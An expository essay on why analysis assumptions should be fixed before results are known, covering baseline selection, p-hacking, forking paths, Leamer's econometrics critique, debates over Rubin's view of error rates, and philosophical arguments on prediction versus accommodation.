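# Precommitting to Assumptions Before Results Are Known

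## What goes wrong when assumptions are chosen after the results are seen?

Precommitting to assumptions means fixing the debatable choices in an analysis before anyone knows what result they will produce. An assumption here is any choice that an argument or analysis needs but the data do not settle, such as which year to compare against, which cases to leave out or what level counts as dangerous. Most quantitative claims rest on several assumptions. An analyst who chooses them after seeing the results can often find a defensible set that leads to a favoured conclusion, so medicine, psychology, economics, banking and public finance have each developed rules about who makes these choices and when.

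### Three baselines for one set of figures

Suppose a company has sold speed cameras to a town and wants the council to renew the contract. Police recorded 80 people injured on the town's roads in 2021, 96 in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 100 in 2024, the first year with cameras. Whether injuries fell depends on the baseline, the figure the company compares 2024 with.

| Baseline | Reason for choosing it | Injuries | Change in 2024 |
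|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Most recent year without cameras | 124 | down 19% |
| Average of 2021 to 2023 | A single year's count is noisy | 100 | none |
| 2021 | Roadworks sent extra traffic through the town in 2022 and 2023, but not in 2024 | 80 | up 25% |

The company reports that injuries fell by 19% from the previous year, and its figures and arithmetic are correct. The company is an interested analyst, a person or organisation that gains if the analysis comes out one way. The council is the reader, the party that must decide how far to believe the analysis. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. The table shows three specifications that differ in a single choice, but a real study can have thousands.

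The company misled the council by looking at the result to choose an assumption, without using false data or invalid reasoning. Reporting 90 for 2024 when the police counted 100 would have been false data. Dividing the drop of 24 by 100 instead of 124, and announcing a fall of 24%, would have been invalid reasoning.

An auditor who checks the report line by line will catch a false figure by comparing it with the police records, and a wrong division by redoing it. The same auditor will accept the baseline, because comparing with the previous year is reasonable. But an opponent of the cameras could write a report using the 2021 baseline, reach the opposite conclusion, and pass the same audit. The fault lies in how the company chose one baseline and dropped the others, which the report doesn't record.

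Suppose the cameras have no effect and the yearly counts vary only by chance, with every year equally likely to be high. A company that had committed itself to the 2023 baseline would then find a fall half the time. A company free to pick between 2021 and 2023 after seeing the counts can report a fall unless 2024 has the highest count of the three years, so it will report one two times in three, and slightly more often if it can also use the three-year average. The two companies' reports may be worded identically, but the second gives the council weaker evidence that the cameras work.

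Legislators have also disagreed about baselines when much larger sums were at stake. In June 2025 the US Senate was considering a bill to make permanent the 2017 income-tax cuts, many of which were due to expire. Extending the cuts is expensive against a current-law baseline, which assumes they lapse, but costs nothing against a current-policy baseline, which assumes they continue. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), from the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimated that the bill's finance title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034, measured against a baseline whose assumptions are set by statute. Against a baseline adjusted by the Senate Budget Committee's Republican chairman, the same title reduced deficits by $0.3 trillion, before interactions with the rest of the bill. Bloomberg's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits,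 CBO Says* (2025) reported that the whole bill would cost nearly $3.3 trillion on the first baseline and save $507.6 billion on the second.

The chairman was within the rules, because CBO (2025) traced the authority for the adjustment to a budget resolution. But Fortune (2025) reported that nobody had ever used a current-policy baseline in reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, and that Republicans wanted one to score the extension as free. CBO published both estimates, so anyone could see how much the choice of baseline changed the result, whereas the town council can't make that comparison because it has only the company's report.

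### Selection and statistical significance

In much of science the favoured conclusion is a "statistically significant" one, which by convention means a p-value of 0.05 or less. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data, such as the difference between two group averages, would be equal to or more extreme than the value observed. The model usually includes the assumption that there is no effect. If there is no effect, and the model's other assumptions hold, a single test will still reach significance about one time in twenty.

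That error rate applies to a single test. In p-hacking, an analyst runs several tests and reports only those that pass. This makes the reported p-values "essentially uninterpretable" (Wasserstein and Lazar), because the reader cannot tell how many tests the analyst ran.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that researchers who choose assumptions after seeing the results can get a statistically significant result for something impossible, even with real participants and a standard statistical method. Undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was younger, at 20.1 years against 21.5 (p = .040).

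The three psychologists then disclosed what their first write-up left out. They had tested 34 students, not 20, and had dropped a third group that heard a children's song. They had checked the results after every ten or so participants without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also asked participants roughly a dozen questions, including one about Canadian quarterbacks, so they could have adjusted for many things besides father's age. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was .33.

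Simmons and colleagues call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, and they measured the effect of four common ones on simulated data that contained no real effect. A researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, or average them, found a significant result in 9.5% of samples. Adding ten observations per group whenever the first test failed gave 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to adjust for gender gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. With all four together, the rate was 60.7%. That rate assumes a researcher who uses every freedom on every dataset, so it is not an estimate of how many published findings are false. But a few minor choices can together make a significant result more likely than not when no effect exists.

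### Selection without intent

Most analysts who choose assumptions after seeing the results can do so without thinking of it as cheating. Simmons and colleagues blame self-serving interpretation of ambiguous choices, and admit to having done it themselves. They checked which reaction times roughly 30 psychology articles had excluded as too fast, and found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could sincerely defend whichever one gave the desired result.

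MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes a range of biases that starts with fraud, the deliberate invention, concealment or distortion of evidence. Advocacy is selective emphasis without outright concealment, and MacCoun finds it defensible where everyone knows the proceedings are adversarial, as in a courtroom. The remaining biases are unintentional. In a "hot" bias, the analyst wants a particular outcome and unintentionally favours it. A "cold" bias comes from mental shortcuts, which can distort the judgement of someone who is trying to be accurate and has no stake in the outcome. A camera company that works out all three percentages and hides two of them falls somewhere between advocacy and fraud. Its analyst could produce the same report innocently by trying the three-year average, feeling that something must be wrong, switching to 2023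 and seeing no reason to look further.

Analysts can bias their conclusions without meaning to if they check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. MacCoun describes an experiment by Ditto and Lopez in which students took a test for a fictitious enzyme that they believed could be dangerous. Those who tested positive were more than twice as likely to test themselves again. An analyst who rechecks only unwelcome results will end up with a welcome one more often than the evidence warrants, without doing anything that feels dishonest. This bias is limited because people seem to need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so it is strongest where several choices are defensible.

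Knowing which side is paying can be enough to bias an expert's judgment. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk instruments. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

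Evidence that political views steer statistical choices in the same way is much weaker. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed an experiment in which 71 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, and Borjas and Breznau found that teams favourable to immigration tended to pick specifications that gave more positive answers. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the association to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams. Correcting it made the effect statistically insignificant. According to a blog post on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics fitted 84 models and found an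 effect distinguishable from zero in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred specification and two close variants. Because the finding depends so heavily on the specification chosen, it deserves little weight compared with the forensic experiment.

Selection can happen when a result is produced or when it is reported. The camera company did the first when it chose its baseline. If it had sold cameras to ten towns and written only about the four where injuries fell, it would have been selecting which results to report. A public register of every study would expose the six missing towns but not the choice of baseline. Simmons and colleagues therefore argue that such a register is useful only if each entry also discloses the choices made within the study.

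Drug trials leave plenty of room for choices within the trial to affect its result. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed head-to-head trials of antipsychotics. No single ranking of the three drugs could produce the circle in the title, but truthful trials with different doses and patients could. The review examined doses, entry criteria, statistical methods and the wording of results as ways a sponsor might influence the outcome.

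### Leamer's complaint

Economists were arguing about this well before psychologists took it up. The best-known statement of the problem is Edward Leamer's *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983). Textbooks of the time told economists to choose a model first and then fit it to the data. In practice, Leamer wrote, economists fitted "many, perhaps thousands, of statistical models" and published the ones they found pleasing. Leamer accepted that the search was often well intentioned, but held that it stripped the standard statistical concepts of their meaning.

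Leamer split the uncertainty of an estimate into two parts, S + M. S is sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as observations accumulate. M is the uncertainty from possibly having the wrong model, which stays the same however large the sample. The data contain no information about the size of M, so the analyst has to judge how large it is.

Leamer's example was the death penalty. A regression on murder rates in 44 US states in 1950, with all the explanatory variables included, implied that each execution deterred about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables had to stay in the model and which they could drop or combine, and calculated the range of estimates each could get. A "right winger", who insisted only on the variables measuring punishment, could get anything from 0.86 to 22.56 murders deterred per execution.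 A "bleeding heart", who insisted on the economic variables, could get anything from 25.59 murders deterred to 12.37 additional murders caused. Three of the five could find either that executions deterred murders or that they caused more. Leamer judged any conclusion from these data too fragile to believe.

Leamer wanted researchers to report how their conclusions change across a whole range of assumptions, an approach he summed up as "The mapping is the message." He also advised them to ask, before examining the data, what they would do if their favourite coefficient came out with the wrong sign. If they would add a missing variable, it belonged in the model from the start. But Leamer did not want researchers to settle everything beforehand, because a theory formed before the facts can be badly wrong and hard to give up, and great discoveries come from going outside one's initial assumptions.

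The ideas were not new even then, but Leamer (1985) recalled in *Self-Interpretation* that they had been "widely ignored" until the combative article appeared. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, a discussion paper written in reply, argued that Leamer's method of extreme bounds was arbitrary in exactly the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. Leamer had partly conceded the point, since somebody still has to decide which assumptions are worth reporting. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), Angrist and Pischke judged that this kind of sensitivity analysis had done some good, but they gave more credit to better research design, above all to real and natural experiments. A good experiment removes the need for some of the disputed assumptions, but many questions do not allow one, and even an experiment leaves its analyst with choices,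 as the Beatles study showed.

Three main remedies address the choices that remain. In preregistration, analysts file a time-stamped record of their hypotheses and methods before they know the results. In multiverse analysis, they run all the specifications judged reasonable and report the spread of answers. The third remedy is to have an independent party make the choices instead of an analyst with a stake in the results.

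The same problem arises when an AI developer argues that its own model is safe to release. The developer benefits from a reassuring answer, and it may choose the tests, the threshold for concern and the kinds of misuse to consider after seeing early results.

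## How can a single honest analysis still mislead?

The camera company misled the council by trying several baselines and reporting the one it liked. An analyst who runs only one comparison and reports it truthfully can mislead a reader just as badly if they look at the data before deciding which comparison to run.

### One test chosen from two

Suppose the council asks its own analyst, who has no stake in the contract, whether the cameras changed the number of injuries. The police count weekday and weekend injuries separately. The analyst charts both, notices that the weekday figure changed more, and thinks of a good reason: commuters pass the cameras every day and learn to slow down. The analyst therefore tests only the weekday figures, gets a p-value of 0.04 and reports it. If the weekend figure had changed more, the analyst would have tested that one instead, for the equally good reason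 that people speed more when the roads are empty.

Suppose the cameras do nothing in 20,000 towns, the two tests are independent, and the figure that stands out on the chart is always the one with the smaller p-value. An analyst who had settled on weekdays beforehand would get a significant result in 1,000 towns, or one in twenty. The analyst who looks at the chart first would get one wherever either figure passes. Weekdays pass in 1,000 towns and weekends in 1,000, but 50 towns are in both groups, so the total is 1,950 towns, or 9.75%. Someone who ran both tests in every town and reported the one with the smaller p-value would be wrong exactly as often.

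The reported p-value is also too low. When there is no effect, the chance that the smaller of two independent p-values is 0.04 or less is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078. The analyst should have reported 0.078, which isn't significant. A colleague who had planned from the start to test weekdays could run the same test on the same figures and correctly report 0.04. The only difference between them is that different data could have led the analyst to report a different test.

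### Four ways to run a test

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe forking paths as the analyses that a researcher would have run if the data had come out differently, even if the researcher ran only one. They write y for the data, T for the test statistic (the number that a test calculates from the data) and φ for the researcher's choices, such as which cases to exclude, how to code the answers and which comparison to make. They use this notation to distinguish four procedures.

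| Procedure | Notation | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classical test | T(y) | Runs the only test under consideration |
| Test chosen in advance | T(y; φ) | Picks one of several possible tests before seeing the data, and preregisters it |
| Forking paths | T(y; φ(y)) | Sees the data, then runs one test, but would have run another on different data |
| Fishing | T(y; φbest(y)) | Runs many tests and reports the best result |

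In the notation for forking paths, the data, y, appear twice. They affect the result directly, because the researcher calculates the test from them, and again through φ(y), because the researcher chose the test partly based on them.

A p-value accounts only for the direct effect. To calculate it, a researcher compares the observed T with the values T would take across all the datasets that chance might have produced if there were no effect. If the test was chosen in advance, φ is the same for all of these datasets, so the comparison is straightforward. Under forking paths, the choice of test depends on the dataset. The researcher would need to know the whole function φ, that is, which test each possible dataset would have led to, but has seen its value for only one.

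In its statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association tells researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran and which ones. Gelman agreed in a comment on that statement, *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, but thought the advice insufficient because readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on other data. The town's analyst could truthfully report running only one test and still leave readers without that information.

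This is also why accusations of p-hacking are often misdirected. Gelman and Loken think that researchers hear the forking-paths criticism as a charge of fishing. The researchers truthfully reply that they ran only one analysis, but that doesn't show they chose it in advance. People who do fish tend to know it, while a researcher on a forking path has nothing similar to admit. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), in *False-Positive Citations*, recalled that colleagues readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance, and thought it was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong.

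### Red and pink shirts

Gelman and Loken's most detailed example is a 2013 study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy. Beall and Tracy surveyed 100 online volunteers and 24 college students, and reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely than other women to be wearing red or pink. They explained this with an evolutionary theory that links red and its shades to sexual attractiveness.

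Beall and Tracy had to decide which participants to count. Their rules required women to be more than five days from the onset of menstruation, but they kept the 9 of 24 students and 22% of the internet sample who were not. The internet sample was supposed to include only women under 40 but included women up to 47. Across both samples, they dropped 31% of participants for giving dates that were too vague or uncertain, which required a judgment about how much vagueness to allow.

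Beall and Tracy found their pattern with red and pink combined, but a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have suited the theory. Gelman and Loken suggest that even white and grey could have been made to fit, since bland clothes might make the pink of a face stand out.

Beall and Tracy had more freedom in choosing which days of the cycle to compare. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14, which they called standard practice in their field, though a US government health site gives days 10 to 17. In a study of fertility and voting published in the same journal in the same year, another team compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have dropped those days, as the other team did, and cited the literature to justify it.

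Finally, the researchers could analyze the two samples together or separately. They reported the same pattern in both. A pattern only among the students would also have made sense, because older women are more often married and might have less reason to signal. The voting study had similarly reported opposite effects for single and married women.

Tracy and Beall replied that they had run the studies only to test one hypothesis, drawn from earlier work. A blog post in their defence, *Monkey butts, menstrual cycles, sex, and the color pink* (2015), adds that they deny having combined the colours after the fact, and that nobody has shown that they tried other combinations. Gelman and Loken accept that there was no fishing, but argue that a single scientific hypothesis ("fertile women wear red") corresponds to many statistical ones, and that Beall and Tracy had not recorded which one they meant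 to test.

A researcher in this position could insist that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data. Gelman and Loken find that hard to believe, partly because two teams in one small field had made different choices, and partly because a researcher with such a firm plan could easily have preregistered it. But they are inferring what Beall and Tracy would have done with different data, which nobody can observe. Their criticism establishes that the published p-value lacks support, though they acknowledge that the finding could still be true.

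A researcher could also admit that different data would have led to a different paper, and see nothing wrong with that, because scientists should report what they find. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this view. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of their argument, describes a project of Gelman's on rich and poor voters whose main patterns emerged only after many looks at the data. Other elections then confirmed those patterns. But a researcher who gives this answer can no longer say that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

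### Thirty-two paths

A handful of small choices multiplies quickly. Take five from the shirt study and allow only two options for each:

- Peak fertility runs from day 6 or from day 7.
- The comparison group is all other days, or only days 17 to 25.
- The colours are red and pink, or red alone.
- Women who did not meet the entry rules stay in or go out.
- The two samples are pooled, or the internet sample stands alone.

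That makes 2⁵, or 32, specifications. If fertility has no effect on clothing, each one has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the 32 tests were independent, the chance that all of them found no effect would be 0.95³², or about 19%, so the chance of at least one false positive would be about 81%.

The 32 tests are far from independent, because they use mostly the same women. Moving the start of peak fertility from day 6 to day 7 reclassifies only those who answered on day 6, so a false positive under one definition will probably also appear under the other. False positives therefore tend to occur together in the same datasets, and more datasets have none than if the tests were independent. If every pair of the 32 test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 52%. At a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 17%, and if all the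 tests were identical it would be 5%.

In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, each of the four freedoms likewise produced fewer false positives than the same number of independent tests would.

| Researcher's freedom | Tests | False positives in simulation | If the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes or their average | 3 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 2 | 7.7% | 9.8% |
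| Choose whether and how to adjust for gender | 4 | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Choose which of three conditions to compare | 4 | 12.6% | 18.5% |

Correlation slows the rise in the false positive rate but doesn't stop it. The first two freedoms together gave a rate of 14.4%, and adding the gender adjustment brought it to 30.9%, about half the 60.7% that all four gave. A stricter threshold only partly helped, because when Simmons and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, a researcher with all four freedoms still got a false positive 21.5% of the time. Repeated peeking alone produced false positives 22% of the time when a researcher started with 10 observations per group and tested again after each further observation per group, up to 50.

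The Beatles experiment by Simmons and colleagues contained forks of this kind as well as deliberate fishing. They also asked the students how old they felt, and those who had heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" felt older, though not significantly so (p = .168). If that difference had been significant, a paper reporting that a song about old age makes people feel old would have looked much more plausible than the one they wrote.

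These rates apply to a researcher who fishes, and they are the maximum for one who doesn't. Gelman and Loken write in American Scientist that choosing a single test after seeing the data has the same effect as fishing. That is true of the town's analyst, who was always drawn to the stronger result. But an analyst who chose between weekdays and weekends by tossing a coin would still have a false-positive rate of 5%. Forking paths do harm to the extent that the choice of test depends on the result. Most researchers presumably fall somewhere between these two analysts, and Gelman and Loken don't estimate where.

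Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large and statistically significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment on a large new sample, with every analysis decision fixed beforehand. If the effect was as large as the first result suggested, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but its p-value was 0.59. A single failure can have other causes, but it is what one would expect if the first result depended heavily on choices made during the analysis.

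The problem also depends on how large the effect is relative to the noise in the data. If injuries in the camera town had dropped to 20 in 2024, all three baselines would have shown a fall of at least 75%, and the choice among them would hardly have mattered. Gelman and Loken's examples all involve small samples, rough measurements and effects that are probably small, where changing the specification can easily turn a null result into a significant one.

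### Do analyses that nobody ran count?

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem* (2017) that researchers need not accept a penalty for analyses they never performed. He grants Gelman and Loken's point under the approach of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who defined the 5% error rate over a long run of repeated studies. A researcher who lets the data decide which test to run will run different tests in different repeats. Ronald Fisher, however, read a p-value as a measure of the evidence in the sample at hand, and Rubin argues that on this reading only the tests actually performed matter. In his view, researchers can therefore escape the problem by replacing the Neyman–Pearson approach with Fisher's or with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior judgement of how likely the hypothesis was.

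Rubin's paper overstates the damage within the Neyman–Pearson school. It describes a researcher with three two-way forks, giving eight possible tests, and puts the false-positive rate at 33.66% (1 − 0.95⁸). That rate would be right for someone who ran all eight and kept the best. Rubin applies it even to "result-neutral" rules, such as transforming scores whenever they are badly skewed. But a researcher following such a rule runs one test per sample. If each test has a 5% error rate in the samples where the rule calls for it, the overall rate is also 5%. Some unrun analyses are indeed harmless, because the result did not influence the choice of test, and this reason holds in either school.

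If the result influenced the choice of analysis, switching to Fisher's approach does not help. Fisher's p-value also counts results more extreme than the observed one, so it depends on data that never occurred. To calculate how often chance would produce such a result, we need to know what the researcher would have counted as a result in those other cases. Gelman regards this as central to what a p-value is.

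Rubin's later work answers this reply by holding the test fixed. Rubin (2023), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, extended the claim to p-hacking, and Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that the relevant error rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports. On this view, the error rate for a report about weekdays is found by imagining the weekday test repeated on every dataset, and it is 5%. The 9.75% belongs to a different claim, that the cameras changed injuries on weekdays, weekends or both, and applying it to weekdays alone would be a fallacy of division. Rubin (2017), in *Do p Values Lose Their Meaning in Exploratory Analyses?*, had compared testing many hypotheses to buying 100 lottery tickets, which makes a win more likely without improving any one ticket's odds.

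The analyst who looks first wrongly announces a weekday effect in 975 of the 20,000 towns, or just under 5%, so Rubin is correct that the weekday hypothesis does not get more than its share of false alarms. But a council receives a weekday report only if weekdays moved more, which happens in 10,000 towns. All 975 false alarms fall among those 10,000, so the error rate for councils holding a weekday report is 9.75%. This rate concerns the weekday hypothesis alone, so there is no fallacy of division. In terms of Rubin's lottery, the analyst is like a gambler who waits for the draw before deciding which ticket to show.

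The statistician Jelle Goeman found another problem when reviewing Rubin's *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (2022). Under Rubin's rules, a researcher who tests 20 colours of jelly bean without any correction may conclude that teal ones cause acne, but not that at least one colour does, because that vaguer claim would require a correction. The specific claim would then need less evidence than the vaguer claim it implies.

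Rubin concedes that hiding null results can bias a broader conclusion, such as "jelly beans cause acne", if those results count as evidence against it. This matters because readers usually care about the broader conclusion. The council wants to know whether cameras prevent injuries, and a flat weekend figure is relevant to that even if nobody tested it. Rubin would rely on critics to ask why the report covered only weekdays. That would work here because anyone can think of weekends, but few readers of the shirt study would have thought to ask about day 6.

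The Bayesian route is more promising because it does not depend on what a researcher would have done with other data, but the analysis must include all the data that did occur. Gelman and Loken show the danger of leaving some out with Daryl Bem's 2011 experiment on extrasensory perception, in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. An analyst who used only that comparison, and assumed beforehand that every success rate was equally likely, would put the probability of a real effect above 99%. Gelman and Loken reject that assumption, given how earlier attempts to find such effects had fared, and object to leaving out the comparisons that Bem did not highlight. For the town, a Bayesian analyst would have to include both the weekday and weekend figures in the model.

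## Does the date of an assumption matter if the argument is the same?

The town's Bayesian analyst would ignore when anyone thought of a hypothesis or chose a baseline. It seems to follow that two reports with the same data, assumptions and reasoning deserve equal belief, even if one analyst fixed the assumptions before seeing the results and the other did so afterwards.

Philosophers have debated this question since at least the 1840s in terms of prediction and accommodation. As most now use the terms, a theory predicts a fact if its author did not use that fact to build the theory, and accommodates it otherwise. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Under this definition, a theory can predict a fact that was already known. Astronomers knew of an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit before Einstein produced general relativity,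 but on the usual account he did not build the theory from it, and physicists took it as strong support. Dates still help to settle whether an author used a fact because, as Choi points out in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, nobody can build a hypothesis from results that do not yet exist.

### The case against timing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill thought such successes would impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why people believe in it. He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason for it, such as an established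 theory, while someone who builds a hypothesis to fit the data may have none. That extra reason makes the earlier hypothesis more credible, so a mere guess is no more credible for having been made first.

The Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson made the same point using probabilities. Suppose two theories each start with a 20% chance of being true. The first implies the result that an experiment then produces. The second has an adjustable parameter with ten equally plausible values, only one of which implies that result, and its author chooses that value after seeing the data. The second theory with that value started with only a 2% chance of being true, so after the result the first theory is ten times as probable. The calculation does not depend on when the author chose the value.

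The argument that the date doesn't matter rests on two premises. How strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on how probable the fact is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The date on which somebody thought of the hypothesis changes neither probability. Alan Musgrave pointed out an odd consequence of rejecting the conclusion. If two scientists independently propose the same theory, and only one of them used a certain observation to build it, then the observation supports the theory only for the scientist who didn't use it.

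Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because they could not have refuted it. Howson gave the counterexample of an urn containing black and white tickets. If 30% of a large number of draws are black, we conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. The draws strongly support this hypothesis even though we used them to build it.

Mill, Keynes and Howson all assume that the reader can see the data, the hypothesis and its rivals. The town's auditor could be such a reader. With the police counts for every year and the roadworks records, the auditor could calculate all three baselines and weigh the reasons for each. The council, however, has only the company's statement that injuries fell by 19%.

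### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a problem because it can lead to overfitting. Data contain noise, and an author who fits a theory too closely to the data builds that noise into the theory.

Suppose a road averages two injuries a year for every thousand vehicles it carries a day, and chance moves each count up or down by about one. An analyst has counts from five roads and wants to forecast the count for a sixth.

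| Vehicles a day (thousands) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Recorded injuries | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | not yet known |
| Best straight line | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| Curve through every point | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 43 |

The line has two adjustable numbers and misses every road slightly. The curve, a polynomial with five adjustable numbers, fits every road perfectly but forecasts 43 injuries on another road that will have about 12. Predicting the fifth road from the first four would have exposed the problem earlier. A curve that fits the first four perfectly forecasts minus 5 injuries on the fifth, where the police recorded 11. The best line through the same four roads forecasts 9.

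Hitchcock and Sober's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory that overfits the data in hand will usually predict new data badly.
2. An author who correctly predicts data they did not use has therefore probably not overfitted the data they did use.
3. An author who fitted all the data at once offers no such assurance.
4. So a reader who cannot check for overfitting directly has more reason to trust the predictor.

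The auditor can compare the line and the curve directly with a standard method, the Akaike Information Criterion. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If the scatter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the line scores −4.4 and the curve −5, leaving out a constant that both share. The line scores better whether its author drew it before or after seeing the fifth road. Hitchcock and Sober accept this. They imagine Penny, who predicts part of the data, and Annie, who accommodates all of it, and hold that when a reader can compare the scores of their theories, knowing who predicted and who accommodated adds nothing. That knowledge does matter to a council that hears only that a formula matches every road.

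They also accept that accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to data already collected, is often harmless, as when someone measures a desk and then states its width.

The score depends on an honest count of the adjustable parameters. Douglas and Magnus (2013) note in *State of the field* that an author can write a complicated curve with all but one of its coefficients already filled in. In the road example, calling four of the five coefficients "assumptions" cuts the penalty from 5 to 1, so the curve scores −1 and beats the line. No formal rule determines when this is legitimate. The auditor has to ask whether anything besides the fit to these five roads supports those four values, and count them as adjustable if nothing does.

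### Evidence about the author

Patrick Maher's coin example is the clearest intuitive case for prediction. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results before any toss, also with heads last, and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same theory of the 100 tosses and the same evidence, but only the forecaster seems worth believing about the last toss. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts, so the forecaster almost certainly has a method, even if such methods are very rare.

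Roger White compared a theorist to an archer whose aim may be good or bad, and in 2003 turned the comparison into a general argument:

1. A theorist has picked a theory that fits the data.
2. If the theorist picked it because it fits, the fit needs no further explanation and is no sign of good aim.
3. If the theorist picked it for other reasons, the fit is more likely if those reasons tend to lead to true theories.
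4. So a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist chooses theories well, and hence that this one is true.

Peter Lipton examined what can go wrong when a theorist tries to make a theory fit known data. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and then learned that some things gain weight when they burn. To save the theory, its defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A reader who spots a fudge like this can mark the theory down without asking about its history. Lipton thought the history still matters because people are bad at judging whether an adjustment is a fudge, and the person who made it may sincerely think it fits in well. Readers who know that an author had to accommodate a fact therefore have reason to suspect a fudge that nobody has noticed.

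Both arguments give the council a reason to prefer a baseline chosen in advance, because it can't examine the company's reasoning. They are weaker for the auditor, who can see the alternatives and judge the reasons for each. White argued that some advantage would remain even for a fully informed reader, since nobody knows exactly how reliable our instruments and rules of evidence are. That seems right, though the point is modest. An auditor unsure how far the roadworks had inflated the counts could learn something from an engineer who had correctly forecast the effect before the work began, because the forecast would be evidence about the engineer's judgement, which the auditor can't inspect.

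A correct forecast can also mislead a reader who does not know how many people made forecasts. Douglas and Magnus recount Eric Barnes's variation on the coin example, in which the successful forecaster is one of a whole community of forecasters and looks like a lottery winner. If 1,024 people each write down their guesses for ten tosses in advance, on average one of them will get all ten right.

### Severe tests

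Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, evaluates the test rather than the theorist. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she argues that data support a claim to the extent that it has passed a severe test. A test is severe only if it would probably have refuted the claim had the claim been false. Choosing a claim after looking at the data often makes it likely that some false claim will pass, and in those cases the data support the chosen claim only weakly.

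Mayo rejects any general ban on using the same data twice. She thinks Giere confused a claim that is sure to fit the data with a claim that would fit the data even if it were false. If a teacher averages a class's test scores and reports the result, the report will fit the scores whatever they are, but it would not fit them if it were false. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo (2026) recalls identifying the type of car that had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. She could use the dent both to find the answer and to confirm it because almost no other fin could have made it.

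Her example of a DNA search shows why the error rate matters more than the searching. If unrelated people match a sample once in a billion comparisons, checking a million innocent people will produce a false match about one time in a thousand. In a study from the 1950s literature, the investigators also searched until something turned up, comparing many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. But they made so many comparisons that chance alone was likely to produce some correlations.

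Hitchcock and Sober complained that Mayo uses two definitions of severity. For the class average, she asks how easily that particular claim could have passed if it were false. For the infant study, she asks how easily the search could have produced at least one false claim. Mayo (2008) replied that both express a single idea of severity. The choice between the two definitions matters because a similar choice divides Rubin from his critics over the weekday report.

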